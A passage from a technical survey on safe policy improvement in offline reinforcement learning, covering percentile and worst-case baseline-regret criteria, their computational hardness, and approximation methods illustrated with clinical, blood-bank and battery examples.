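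Maximising xᵀμ under this constraint is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) notes that commercial solvers handle such programs efficiently.

Take a single decision in which the baseline action has a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an alternative has a mean of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two are independent, ζ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. If the alternative goes to a share w of patients, the mean difference is 0.2w and its standard deviation is w√(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.316w. The constraint becomes

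0.2w − 1.645 · 0.316w ≥ −0.1

which holds for w up to about 0.31. Switching all patients would fail with a probability of 17%, so a clinic that had to treat everyone alike would keep the baseline. At ζ = 0 even a small share is unsafe, because w scales the gain and the loss alike and leaves the sign of the difference unchanged. With about nine times as much data on the alternative, its standard deviation would drop to 0.1, and if its mean stayed at 1.2, the clinic could switch everyone.

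The result also depends on the covariance. If the two rewards had a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rest on the same doubtful measurement, much of the uncertainty would cancel in the difference and w could rise to 0.57. A clinic that wrongly assumed this correlation would treat too many patients with the alternative.

A Gaussian posterior is a reasonable approximation when each mean reward is estimated from many observations, but less so when data are scarce. After one success in one trial, the Dirichlet(2, 1) posterior has a 5% quantile of 0.22 for the success rate, while a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.28. The error can be much larger for other distributions. By Cantelli's inequality, a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the clinic example can have a failure probability of up to 27% at w = 0.31. To keep that probability to at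 most 5% for every such distribution, the clinic would have to replace 1.645 with √19, about 4.36, which reduces the permitted share to 0.085.

*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* also objects, in general terms, that the Gaussian program needs the precise reward distribution as input. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* requires only partial knowledge of the distribution. Its policy maximises the expected reward under the worst distribution consistent with that knowledge, and is computable in polynomial time under mild technical conditions. However, this criterion is still an average over environments, so it does not limit the probability of failure.

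Assuming known transitions is more restrictive for a clinic than assuming known rewards, because its main question is usually how patients respond to treatment. In the maintenance drug example, fixing p at 0.9 gives a return of 6.9 with no uncertainty, although the 5% quantile of the return is 3.1 when p is uncertain. Even a perfect posterior over rewards would not reveal this error.

### The second-order approximation for Dirichlet transitions

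For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet posterior, Delage and Mannor used an approximation that Mannor and colleagues had developed in 2007. Write P_π as its posterior mean P̄_π plus a random deviation D, and let X = (I − γP̄_π)⁻¹. The inverse in the formula for the return then expands into a series:

(I − γP_π)⁻¹ = X + γXDX + γ²XDXDX + …

The deviation D averages to zero over the posterior, so the second term vanishes from the mean. Dropping everything after the third term leaves

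F(π) = p₀ᵀX r_π + γ² p₀ᵀX E[DXD] X r_π

The survey gives a formula for E[DXD] in terms of the posterior covariances, so a computer can evaluate F quickly for any policy. For the maintenance drug, F is 6.9 + 2.4 = 9.3, close to the exact posterior mean of 9.2. The close match is partly luck, because the next two terms of the series are −2.1 and +4.7. With only eight observations, the deviations are too large for the series to converge.

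F approximates the posterior mean, although the criterion concerns a low quantile. Using F is justified because the mean and the quantile converge as data accumulate. Let N* be the number of observations of the least observed state-action pair. Delage and Mannor proved that the policy with the highest F falls short of the best possible quantile by at most a constant times 1/√(δN*). Chebyshev's inequality makes this form plausible, because a quantile at level δ lies at most about 1/√δ standard deviations below the mean, and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√N*. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% therefore requires five times as much data for the same bound.

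When data are scarce, maximising F can lead to incautious choices. Suppose the clinic's baseline is an older drug with a return of 7.9, whose probability of keeping a patient healthy is known from a large log to be almost exactly 0.92. The new drug has an F of 9.3, so a learner that maximises F would switch to it, even though the posterior probability that it is worse than the old one is 0.92⁹, or 47%. The correction term raises the new drug's score because the drug's effect is uncertain.

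The theorem does not exclude this, since it bounds the distance from the best quantile but does not guarantee a minimum performance for the chosen policy. If even one state-action pair is missing from the log, N* is zero and the bound is vacuous.

F is also not concave in the policy, so its maximum can be hard to find, although the survey reports that global optimisation methods gave useful solutions in practice. With independent Dirichlet distributions, F can be evaluated efficiently but efficient maximisation is not guaranteed, so Meraklı and Küçükyavuz overstate the result when they describe this case as efficiently solvable.

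A clinic can still use F to propose a policy, check it on fresh draws from the posterior, and keep the baseline if the policy fails. It could also collect more data where the uncertainty matters most. An earlier conference paper by Delage and Mannor, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposes a strategy for cases where such data can be obtained by spending money or time.

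### Replacing the quantile with a tail average

Another option is to replace the quantile in the criterion with expected shortfall, which is the mean over the worst fraction δ of the posterior. The quantile is the upper edge of that fraction, so the mean can't exceed it. If the expected shortfall of the difference in return is at least −ζ, the original safety constraint therefore also holds.

Expected shortfall also accounts for the size of a failure. The earlier example included a policy that lost 34 points with a probability of 4% and still passed at ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Its worst 5% consists of that loss and a further 1% with a loss of 1 point, which gives a mean of −27.4, so the stricter test rejects it. But the test also rejects some policies that the original constraint would rightly accept. Treatment A, which loses 3 points with a probability of 4% and otherwise gains 1, has an expected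 shortfall of −2.2 and would fail at ζ = 1.

The survey describes an algorithm by Chen and Bowling (2012) for criteria of this kind. The algorithm draws N environments from the posterior and averages a policy's return over the k in which it does worst. Optimising this average amounts to a game against an opponent who picks from the worst draws, which known methods can solve approximately. Chen and Bowling's condition for solving a criterion efficiently is that the weight on an outcome does not increase as outcomes get better. Expected shortfall meets this condition, but a quantile does not, because it puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse.

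The running time is polynomial in the number of steps when only rewards are uncertain, but exponential when transitions are uncertain, because the best policy may then depend on everything that has happened so far. An exponential running time may be manageable for a five-step treatment, but not for insulin dosing over thousands of steps.

### A finite list of environments

Exact optimisation is possible if the posterior consists of a finite list of environments, or if a sample of draws stands in for it. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz formulate this as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. They minimise costs. In terms of returns, with qₖ as the probability of draw k, their program is

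maximise y

subject to Σₖ qₖ zₖ ≥ 1 − δ

p₀ᵀvₖ ≥ y − (1 − zₖ) C, for every draw k

vₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ Rₖ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Pₖ(s′ | s, a) vₖ(s′) ], for every draw k and state s

The variable zₖ is 1 if the policy has to reach the floor y in draw k and 0 if it may fail there. The constant C is large enough to switch off the second constraint when zₖ is 0. The last line computes the policy's value in each draw. Adapting the program to the relative constraint is simple, because we can compute the baseline's return in each draw beforehand.

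The last line multiplies two unknowns, π(a | s) and vₖ(s′), which makes the program non-convex. For deterministic policies, each π(a | s) is 0 or 1, and Meraklı and Küçükyavuz replace the line with linear inequalities that give the same solution. A solver can then search over these 0–1 choices, discarding groups that can't beat the best policy found so far.

But excluding randomised policies can rule out better solutions. In one example, a policy must do well in two possible environments. One action has a cost of 0 per step and the other a cost of 2, and these costs are swapped in the second environment. Always taking the same action gives an expected discounted cost of 2/(1 − γ) in the worse environment, while choosing by coin toss at each step gives 1/(1 − γ) in both. A single known environment always has a deterministic optimal policy, so randomising helps here only because the environment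 is uncertain.

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz tested the method on a blood bank that decides each week how many collection vehicles to send out. Their problems had 6 to 16 states, 3 to 5 actions and 50 to 1,000 draws. At a confidence level of 95%, the solver found the optimal deterministic policy within an hour in 146 of 225 problems. The smallest problems took about half a second, but the solver finished none of the five with 16 states, 5 actions and 100 draws. All of these problems have fewer states than the 25-state grid that Laroche and colleagues used in their tests.

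The unfinished runs still produced useful policies. Even in the group of problems with the largest remaining gap, the best policy found was provably within about 8.4% of the optimum on average. Much of the progress came from preparing each problem before solving it, and without this step the solver finished only 60 problems. For example, a draw must be among the failures if even its best policy has a higher cost under that draw than the quantile some known policy achieves, so the solver can fix that draw's zₖ at 0 in advance.

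Compared with the policy that is best for the average parameters, the optimisation lowered the 95% quantile of the cost by 3.8% on average and by 23% in the group where it helped most. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) also describes earlier exact mixed-integer methods as limited to small environments, and proposes new exact methods.

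If the list is a sample from a continuous posterior, an exact solution for the list may not be safe under the posterior. The solver picks the policy that does best on the sampled draws, so the optimizer's curse applies again, and the policy will tend to fail more often on new draws.

A sufficiently large sample prevents this. With 16 states and 5 actions there are 5¹⁶ deterministic policies, about 150 billion. A policy with a failure probability above 5% has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of passing all n draws. At n = 561, these chances sum to less than 5% over all 150 billion policies. A solver that requires the policy to pass in all 561 draws can therefore search every deterministic policy and still return a safe one with 95% confidence, if the posterior is right. For a fixed number of actions, the number of draws needed grows only linearly with the number of states.

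Requiring every draw to pass makes the solution more conservative, but the solver no longer has to choose which draws may fail. In the blood bank problems, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz also ran a faster version that considers only policies that never send more vehicles when stocks are higher. It took 47 seconds on average when every draw had to pass and 636 seconds when 5% could fail. The solver must still find one policy that does well in every environment on a list. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz note that this worst-case problem is also NP-hard, and a reduction from the satisfiability problem in logic shows the same for worst-case comparisons with a baseline.

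## Why is a worst-case improvement over the baseline hard to compute even without a posterior?

Petrik and colleagues avoid the posterior altogether. They use the log to build an ambiguity set Ξ, a set of environments that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and look for the policy that solves

maximise over π: min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

The inner minimum is the robust baseline regret of π. Despite the name, a positive value is good, because π then improves on the baseline by at least that much in every environment in Ξ.

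Any solution is safe if the true environment M* is in Ξ. The baseline differs from itself by 0 in every environment, so the best policy π_S has a minimum of at least 0, and therefore

ρ(π_S, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ≥ min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π_S, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ] ≥ 0

This is a frequentist guarantee with a tolerance of ζ = 0. It holds for any policy whose minimum improvement over the baseline is at least 0, not only the best one. But checking that condition requires computing the minimum or a lower bound on it, and the minimum is hard to compute.

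### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Petrik and colleagues give an example with two states and no discounting. In the first state, action a₂ always earns 2. Action a₁ leads to the second state in environment M₁ but ends the episode with a reward of 1 in M₂. The second state offers a choice between 2 and 3. The baseline takes a₁ and then the action worth 2. A new policy should obviously take the action worth 3 instead, which leaves only the first action to decide:

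| Policy | Return in M₁ | Return in M₂ | Gain in M₁ | Gain in M₂ | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, then the better action | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁ or a₂ by coin toss | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every deterministic policy guarantees an improvement of 0, and the even mixture guarantees 1/2. The mixture's guarantee stays the same if Ξ also contains the environments in between, where a₁ leads to the second state with some probability p. In those environments a₁ gains p and a₂ gains 1 − p, so the even mixture gains 1/2 for every p. If all rewards were 100 times larger, the mixture would guarantee 50 and the deterministic policies would still guarantee 0. Therefore, no constant factor can bound the loss from excluding randomised policies.

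In M₂, however, the half of patients who receive a₁ do worse than they would have on a₂, and a hospital that must give every patient the same treatment gets no guaranteed gain.

When safety is judged by the worst-case gain, a mixture that picks one of two safe policies at random at the start of each episode is also safe. This isn't guaranteed under the percentile criterion. In each environment, the mixture's gain is the weighted average of the two policies' gains, so its guaranteed gain is at least the weighted average of their guaranteed gains.

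### Judging both policies in the same environment

A second example from Petrik and colleagues shows how much an algorithm can lose by bounding the two returns separately. The model is exact in the first state, where the optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline. Both policies then take the same action in a second state, where it is worth either +10 or −10.

| Environment | Optimal policy | Baseline policy | Difference |
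|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Bad outcome | −9 | −10 | 1 |

A test that bounds each policy's return separately compares the optimal policy's lowest return, −9, with the baseline's highest, +10, and rejects the optimal policy. Yet the optimal policy's return is exactly 1 higher than the baseline's in both environments, so its robust baseline regret is 1.

If the sure gain in the first state were g instead of 1, the separate test would accept the optimal policy only if −10 + g > 10, so it would reject any gain up to 20. A wider range of outcomes in the second state would make it reject even larger gains. To accept the gain of 1, it would need enough data on the second state to narrow the range from ±10 to less than ±0.5, even though these data have no bearing on which policy is better.

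The uncertainty cancels completely only because both policies reach the second state equally often. If the new policy reached it in half of all episodes and otherwise earned nothing more, the difference would be 1 + 5 − 10 = −4 after the good outcome and 1 − 5 + 10 = 6 after the bad one, so the new policy would no longer be a guaranteed improvement.

### How the worst case encodes a logical formula

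Computing the worst-case improvement means finding the environment in Ξ where the new policy does worst relative to the baseline. With only one fixed policy, finding the worst environment can be easy. For example, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that a linear program does this in polynomial time if each transition probability lies in a known interval. With two policies, the same transitions have to make the new policy's return low and the baseline's return high.

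Petrik and colleagues argue that this is NP-hard by a reduction from the satisfiability problem. An instance of that problem is a logical formula made of clauses, such as

(a or b) and (not a or b)

The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In this example, setting b to true does this. In general, the problem is NP-hard.

This formula can be turned into an environment with a test state for each of its four literals ("a", "b", "not a" and "b" again). Each test state has one action and two possible successors, "yes" and "no". The ambiguity set allows any probability of "yes" in each test, independently of the others. The adversary claims that a literal is true by choosing "yes" in its test.

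The baseline policy visits the tests of the first clause until one gives "yes", then does the same for each remaining clause. It earns +1 if every clause has a "yes" and 0 otherwise.

The new policy checks the claims for contradictions. It first visits the test for "not a" and, if the result is "yes", visits the test for "a". If that result is also "yes", the claims contradict each other and the policy earns 0. If no variable has contradictory claims, it earns −1.

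Each test has only one action, so both policies face the same transition there. They take different actions only after the result. The improvement can't fall below −1 − (+1) = −2, and it reaches that value only if there is a "yes" in every clause and no claims contradict each other. Such claims describe a satisfying assignment, and any satisfying assignment yields such claims. The minimum is therefore −2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

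Now add a third clause, "not b", which makes the formula unsatisfiable. It gets a fifth test, and the new policy also checks whether "not b" and either "b" test both give "yes". The adversary can now satisfy only one of the two aims:

| Formula | Tests set to "yes" | Baseline's return | New policy's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clauses | both "b" tests | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Three clauses | both "b" tests | 0 | −1 | −1 |
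| Three clauses | both "b" tests and "not b" | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Each policy visits each test at most once, so the difference in return is linear in the probability of "yes" in any one test when the others stay fixed. The adversary can therefore move each probability in turn to 0 or 1 without doing worse.

Suppose the new policy also receives a guaranteed reward of 1.5 at the start. Its worst-case difference becomes −0.5 if the formula is satisfiable and at least +0.5 if it is not. A fast algorithm for checking whether this one policy improves on the baseline throughout Ξ would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

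One test per literal is enough if each variable appears negated at most once, as in this example. Satisfiability remains NP-hard for such formulas. For other formulas, the new policy might need to remember earlier results, which a policy that depends only on the present state cannot do. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests per literal to avoid this problem. With a discount factor below 1, the proof also needs waiting steps that make all rewarded paths equally long.

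### Errors in the original proof and their repair

The preprint by Petrik and colleagues has some signs reversed. For a satisfying assignment, it gives returns of 1 for the new policy and −1 for the baseline, but states that the difference is −2. The returns must be −1 for the new policy and +1 for the baseline.

The preprint then extends the result from one given policy to the search for the best one, by adding a penalty of 3 to every action of the baseline. The penalty exceeds anything a policy can gain by taking those actions, so the best new policy never takes them. The new policy's return is −1 or 0. If the baseline incurs the penalty k times, the baseline's return is −3k or −3k + 1, though the preprint omits the minus signs. The largest guaranteed improvement is 3k − 2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 3k − 1 if it is not.

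A more serious problem than the signs is that the two policies in this last step take different actions in the states where the transitions are uncertain. If the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, the adversary can choose one outcome for the new policy's action and another for the baseline's. It can then reach 3k − 2 for every formula, so the construction no longer distinguishes satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

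Engelen and colleagues point out that the 2016 proof works only under a restriction on the policies. They give a proof without this restriction for comparing two fixed policies. In that proof, the uncertain transitions belong to states with a single action, like the tests above. If the penalty of 3 applies only to the baseline's actions outside the tests, the proof also extends to finding the best policy. The 2016 result is therefore correct, although its original proof is not. In this construction, however, the best new policy is obvious, and only the size of its guaranteed improvement is hard to compute.

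### Why independence doesn't help

The problem of maximising the worst-case return of a single policy is called a robust MDP. The usual assumption that makes it tractable is that the transitions of one state-action pair place no restriction on those of another. The adversary can then choose the transitions for each pair separately, and the best worst-case value of a state satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ min over P in Ξ(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ]

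where Ξ(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for that pair. For each pair, the adversary shifts as much probability as possible to the successors with the lowest values. How the patient arrived in state s makes no difference.

In the difference between two returns, it does. Let x_π(s, a) and x_b(s, a) be the discounted occupancies of the new policy and the baseline, and V_π and V_b their values. Shifting a small probability ε from successor s′ to successor s″ changes the difference in return by about

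γ ε { x_π(s, a) [V_π(s″) − V_π(s′)] − x_b(s, a) [V_b(s″) − V_b(s′)] }

With the first term alone, the occupancy would affect only the size of the change, and the adversary would look for the successor with the lowest V_π. With both terms, the shift can hurt the new policy and the baseline at once, and which effect is larger depends on the occupancies, which in turn depend on the transitions in earlier states. In the three-clause formula, a "yes" in the first test for "b" can serve the adversary by helping the baseline to its reward of +1. But if the test for "not b" also gives "yes", the two answers expose a contradiction, which works against the adversary. The best setting of one test therefore depends on another, even though Ξ allows every combination.

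The adversary's actions are the transitions, and it is in effect looking for one policy that works in two decision processes. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) study the general problem of finding one policy with a high average return over several models, which they describe as NP-hard.

Robust MDPs can be intractable even for a single policy when the uncertainty is not independent between states. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proves that finding a policy with a given worst-case return is NP-hard when only a limited number of states deviate from their expected behaviour, even if the possible parameters of each state lie on a line between two points. Comparing a policy with a baseline creates a similar dependence between states even when the ambiguity set has none.

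### Worst cases between the extremes

If neither policy can return to an uncertain state-action pair that both use, the worst case lies at extreme points of the ambiguity set, so one can find it by trying every combination. With 20 such pairs that each have two extreme settings, this means solving about a million environments, which is feasible if each is small. With 100 pairs, there are about 10³⁰ environments, which is too many to solve.

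If a policy can return to such a pair, even this search may miss the worst case. In an example by Engelen and colleagues, a treatment attempt fails with an unknown probability x and otherwise leads to a state worth 2, at γ = 1/2. After a failure, one policy returns to the start and tries again, and the other gives up and earns nothing. If the first is the baseline, the two returns are

baseline: (1 − x) / (1 − x/4)

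new policy: 1 − x

The new policy falls short by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This is 0 at x = 0, where no attempt fails, and at x = 1, where every attempt fails, but giving up is worse for every x in between. The shortfall is largest at x = 4 − 2√3 (about 0.54), where it is 7 − 4√3 (about 0.072). A clinic that checked only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that the new policy is never worse than the baseline.

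An environment can contain many such cycles, so its worst case can be a sum of many square roots. No known polynomial-time algorithm decides whether such a sum exceeds a given whole number, because the sum and the number can be extremely close. Engelen and colleagues show that comparing two policies is at least as hard as this problem, even with independent uncertainty. If the uncertainty is coupled across pairs, the comparison becomes as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables is ever positive on a given range.

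### Regret against the best policy

Much of the literature uses "regret" for a different quantity. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines it as the loss relative to the optimal policy for each environment, and seeks the policy that minimises the largest loss. Such a policy need not be safe. Suppose the best returns in two environments are 10 and 20. The baseline earns 10 and 4, and a new policy earns 8 and 15. The new policy is better by this criterion because its largest regret is 5, while the baseline's is 16. But it earns 2 less than the baseline in the first environment.

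Engelen and colleagues prove that minimising this kind of regret is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty is independent and every uncertain transition has only two possible successors. Here, choosing the policy is part of the difficulty, because the policy has to encode an assignment that the adversary then tries to refute.

An earlier paper, *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), seems to contradict this. It claims that if uncertainties are independent, dynamic programming minimises regret exactly. If both results apply to the same kind of uncertainty, it must sometimes take more than polynomial time, unless satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time. The dynamic program may also be inexact. For a known environment, the recursion correctly adds up the gaps between the chosen actions and the best ones. But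 each gap depends on transitions in later states, so an adversary who treats every state separately could combine gaps from different environments, which would overstate the regret.

### The exception of a known baseline

The comparison with a baseline becomes tractable if the transitions of every state-action pair that the baseline uses are known exactly and the other pairs have independent uncertainty. The proof by Petrik and colleagues takes two lines:

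1. The baseline's return depends only on those transitions, so ρ(π_b, M) equals the same constant c for every M in Ξ.
2. Therefore max_π min_M [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ] = max_π min_M ρ(π, M) − c, and the maximisation on the right is an ordinary robust MDP.

Known algorithms solve this robust MDP in polynomial time for their ambiguity sets, which limit the sum of the absolute errors for each state-action pair. The MDP also has a deterministic solution, so a hospital no longer has to randomise. In the two-state example, the baseline takes the uncertain action a₁, so the exception doesn't apply. If the hospital knew the probability p that a₁ leads to the second state, it could choose a₁ for p above 1/2 and a₂ otherwise, which would guarantee a gain of at least 1/2 without a coin toss.

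A weaker condition is enough for checking a given policy rather than finding the best one. Engelen and colleagues note that if the uncertainty is independent and the two policies share no uncertain state-action pair, the adversary can choose the worst transitions for the new policy and the best for the baseline at the same time. The minimum difference is then exactly the new policy's lowest return minus the baseline's highest, which can be computed in polynomial time. Bounding the two returns separately, which led to the wrong comparison of −9 with +10, is therefore exact under this condition.

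A finite log is never enough to determine the baseline's transitions exactly, but it usually contains far more data on them than on any others. The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues treats the baseline's transitions as known.

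## How do worst-case models approximate the criterion, and what do they give away?

The exact worst-case improvement over the baseline is generally too hard to compute, so practical methods compute something easier, usually a lower bound on it. If the bound is negative, the method rejects the policy, even though the policy may be an improvement. With a loose bound, the clinic therefore loses good policies or needs more data to get them accepted.

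### How large the ambiguity set has to be

Petrik and colleagues derive the size of their set from the concentration inequality for observed frequencies. They allow each state-action pair an error probability of δ/(|S||A|), so that the total is at most δ, and solve for the distance:

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

The set Ξ contains every environment whose transition probabilities for each state-action pair (s, a) are within a distance e(s, a) of the estimated ones. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which can't exceed 2.

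With 25 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 10 observations of a pair, e is about 2.2, so the set excludes nothing and the patient could end up in any state. The bound drops below 2 at 13 observations, reaches 0.5 at about 200 and reaches 0.1 at about 5,000.

Most of this demand comes from the term 2^|S|. With 250 states, a distance of 0.5 takes about 1,470 observations per pair, and there are ten times as many pairs. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the requirement by only 9%. Knowing that each pair has at most four possible successors has a larger effect, because 2⁴ can then replace 2²⁵, and ten observations give a distance of 1.44.

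In a robust MDP, the adversary uses this distance to move up to e/2 of the probability from the most valuable successors to the least valuable one. In the earlier process, the successors worth 10, 5 and −1 appear in the log 4, 6 and 1 times. For this single pair and δ = 0.2, the formula gives e ≈ 0.82, so the adversary can move 0.41, which is all of the probability of the best successor and a little of the second. The value drops from 6.27 to about 2.0, although the true value is 5.3 and the lower 80% quantile of the posterior is 5.16. Doing without a prior lowers the guaranteed value by more than three points in this example.

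### Three ways to use the set

The standard method solves the robust MDP, which gives the policy π₀ with the best worst-case return, and accepts it only if

min over M in Ξ of ρ(π₀, M) > max over M in Ξ of ρ(π_b, M)

Otherwise it returns the baseline. If the true environment is in Ξ, the new policy's true return is at least the left side and the baseline's is at most the right side, so the result is safe.

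A second method avoids the adversary and solves an ordinary MDP. It keeps the estimated transitions but subtracts a penalty from each reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ R_max / (1 − γ)) · e(s, a)

R_max is the largest absolute reward. No state can have a value above R_max/(1 − γ), so the penalty is at least as large as any loss an error of e could cause. The return with penalised rewards is therefore a lower bound on the true return, and the method compares it with the baseline's best case as before. At γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the penalty is 19e per step. With 5,000 observations of a pair, it is still 1.9, nearly as large as the whole range of rewards from −1 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 7 million observations per pair.

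Petrik and colleagues put the two bounds in order. With ρ̃ for the return under penalised rewards,

max_π min_M [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ] ≥ max_π min_M ρ(π, M) − max_M ρ(π_b, M) ≥ max_π ρ̃(π) − max_M ρ(π_b, M)

Whenever the penalty method finds an improvement, the robust MDP finds one too, and whenever the robust MDP does, so would exact regret minimisation.

Both approximations adopt or reject a policy as a whole. The third method, approximate regret minimisation, can change the policy in some states and keep the baseline in others. It sets e to zero for the action that the baseline takes in each state, leaves the other errors as they are, and solves the resulting robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues justify this on the grounds that there is more data on the baseline's actions and that errors in the transitions often affect the new policy and the baseline alike.

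A single decision shows how the methods differ. Suppose 60% of 1,000 patients recovered on the standard treatment and 75% of 200 patients on a new drug. With two treatments, two outcomes and δ = 0.05, the formula puts the true recovery rates within 5.0 and 11.3 percentage points of these figures. The last column gives the number of patients on the new drug that each method would need before switching, if 75% of them recovered:

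| Method | New drug | Standard treatment | Decision | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | 0.750 | 0.600 | Switch | Any number |
| Approximate regret minimisation | 0.637 | 0.600 | Switch | 113 |
| Robust MDP | 0.637 | 0.650 | Keep | 256 |
| Reward penalty | 0.525 | 0.650 | Keep | 1,023 |

The penalty method needs four times as many patients as the robust MDP because its penalty is based on the whole distance e, while the adversary in the robust MDP can move a probability of only e/2 from recovery to failure.

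Approximate regret minimisation switches early because it gives up the guarantee. The true rates could be 0.65 for the standard treatment and 0.64 for the drug, in which case switching would be a small mistake. In general, removing errors from the set leaves the adversary fewer environments to choose from, so the improvement the method computes is an upper bound on the improvement guaranteed over Ξ.

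Petrik and colleagues prove that the first two methods are safe but state no such theorem for the third. A weaker guarantee does follow from their bound on how far an error in the transitions can change a return. Let e_b be the largest error among the baseline's own state-action pairs. Replacing the true transitions of these pairs with the estimated ones gives an environment in the smaller set, where the new policy is at least as good as the baseline. Undoing the replacement changes each of the two returns by at most γR_max e_b/(1 − γ)². The method is therefore safe for a tolerance of

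ζ = 2γ R_max e_b / (1 − γ)²

This tolerance shrinks to zero as data on the baseline accumulate, but slowly. At γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, it is 760e_b, while the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40. In the environment with 25 states, the guarantee is therefore vacuous until every state-action pair that the baseline uses has about 18,000 observations.

The theorems also bound how far a policy can fall short of the best one in the true environment. For the estimated model, the bound depends on the largest error at any state-action pair. For exact regret minimisation and the two safe approximations, it depends only on the average errors along the paths of the optimal policy and the baseline, so gaps in the data elsewhere do not loosen it. The bound is the same for all three, even though exact regret minimisation can outperform the robust MDP by an arbitrarily large margin.

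### Results on a website and a battery

Petrik and colleagues first compared the methods on a model of customers using a website. Its 36 states form a grid, with 12 columns for the stage of the visit and 3 rows for traits such as satisfaction. The rewards depend only on the column, but the row determines how often an action fails. The baseline policy ignores the rows.

Averaged over 40 runs, approximate regret minimisation improved on the baseline even with small logs, where it did much better than the other methods. It changed the baseline's actions only where the model was good. The policy from the estimated model could be far worse than the baseline, and the penalty method was extremely conservative.

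The logs came from a policy that chose its actions at random, so they contained no more data on the baseline's actions than on the others. One of the two reasons for treating the baseline's transitions as known therefore did not apply, but the method still performed well.

In the second test, the owner of a battery buys and sells electricity as prices change. The physics of the battery is known, so the only thing to estimate is how prices move between 10 levels. With 100 states and 10 actions, a general model has 1,000 unknown distributions, each over 100 successors, while the price model has 10, each over 10 successors. By the formula for e, the price model reaches the same precision with about 650 times fewer observations in total. The baseline was optimal for a simplified market with three price levels. Averaged over 5 runs, approximate regret minimisation gave the best results in most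 cases.

Neither test can confirm that the failure probability is at most 5%. An average can be positive even when some runs fall below the baseline. Even if none of the 40 runs had fallen below it, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7% at 95% confidence, or up to 45% with only 5 runs.

### Credible regions

A user with a prior can build the ambiguity set from the posterior instead. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* describes the usual construction, which uses credible regions (sets with a chosen posterior probability). For each state-action pair, the algorithm draws many vectors of transition probabilities from the posterior and averages them. The region is the smallest ball around this average that contains a share 1 − δ/(|S||A|) of the draws. Together, the regions contain the true environment with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, so the worst-case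 return of the robust MDP is a lower bound on the true return with the same confidence.

Such regions are larger than necessary for two reasons. The first is that δ is divided among the state-action pairs. With 25 states and 4 actions, a δ of 5% leaves 0.05% for each pair, so each region has to cover 99.95% of the draws, which means all of them if there are fewer than 2,000.

The second reason is that a region limits the whole vector of transition probabilities, while the user needs a limit on one number, the return. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) and the confidence level is 80%. A credible region based on 100 draws has a radius of 0.277, and its worst vector, (0.50, 0.32, 0.18), gives a guaranteed return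 of 0.025. The paper puts the quantile of the return itself at 0.17.

The return here is 0.25 − 1.25p₃, so it depends only on p₃, the probability of the bad outcome. Shifting probability between the first two outcomes doesn't change the return, but it counts towards the distance, and most of the uncertainty is about such shifts. The standard deviation is 0.11 for p₁ but only 0.045 for p₃. As a result, the posterior probability that the return falls below 0.025 is only 2%. This floor therefore holds with 98% confidence rather than the 80% the user asked for, and it is much lower than 80% confidence requires.

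The exact quantile is about 0.153, slightly below the published 0.17. The return reaches 0.17 with a probability of only 73%. Estimating a quantile from a hundred draws can easily produce an error of this size.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* reduces the waste by changing the shape of the region. It proves that the guaranteed return falls short of the best possible quantile by at most the region's largest span divided by 1 − γ. The span is the greatest difference in expected value between two vectors in the region, so a region can be wide in directions that do not affect the value without increasing the span. The algorithm therefore gives more weight to errors in the probabilities of unusually good or bad successor states. In the same example, the paper reports a guarantee of −0.06 for a region with equal weights and 0.16 for a weighted one of about the same volume.

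The right weights depend on the values of the successor states, which depend on the policy. The algorithm takes these values from the best policy for the average model, then recalculates the radius so that the region still covers enough draws. In a frequentist version, the weights must come from separate data, because the concentration inequality assumes the weights do not depend on the observations.

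### Taking the quantile at each state

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* does without an explicit region. Its algorithm computes

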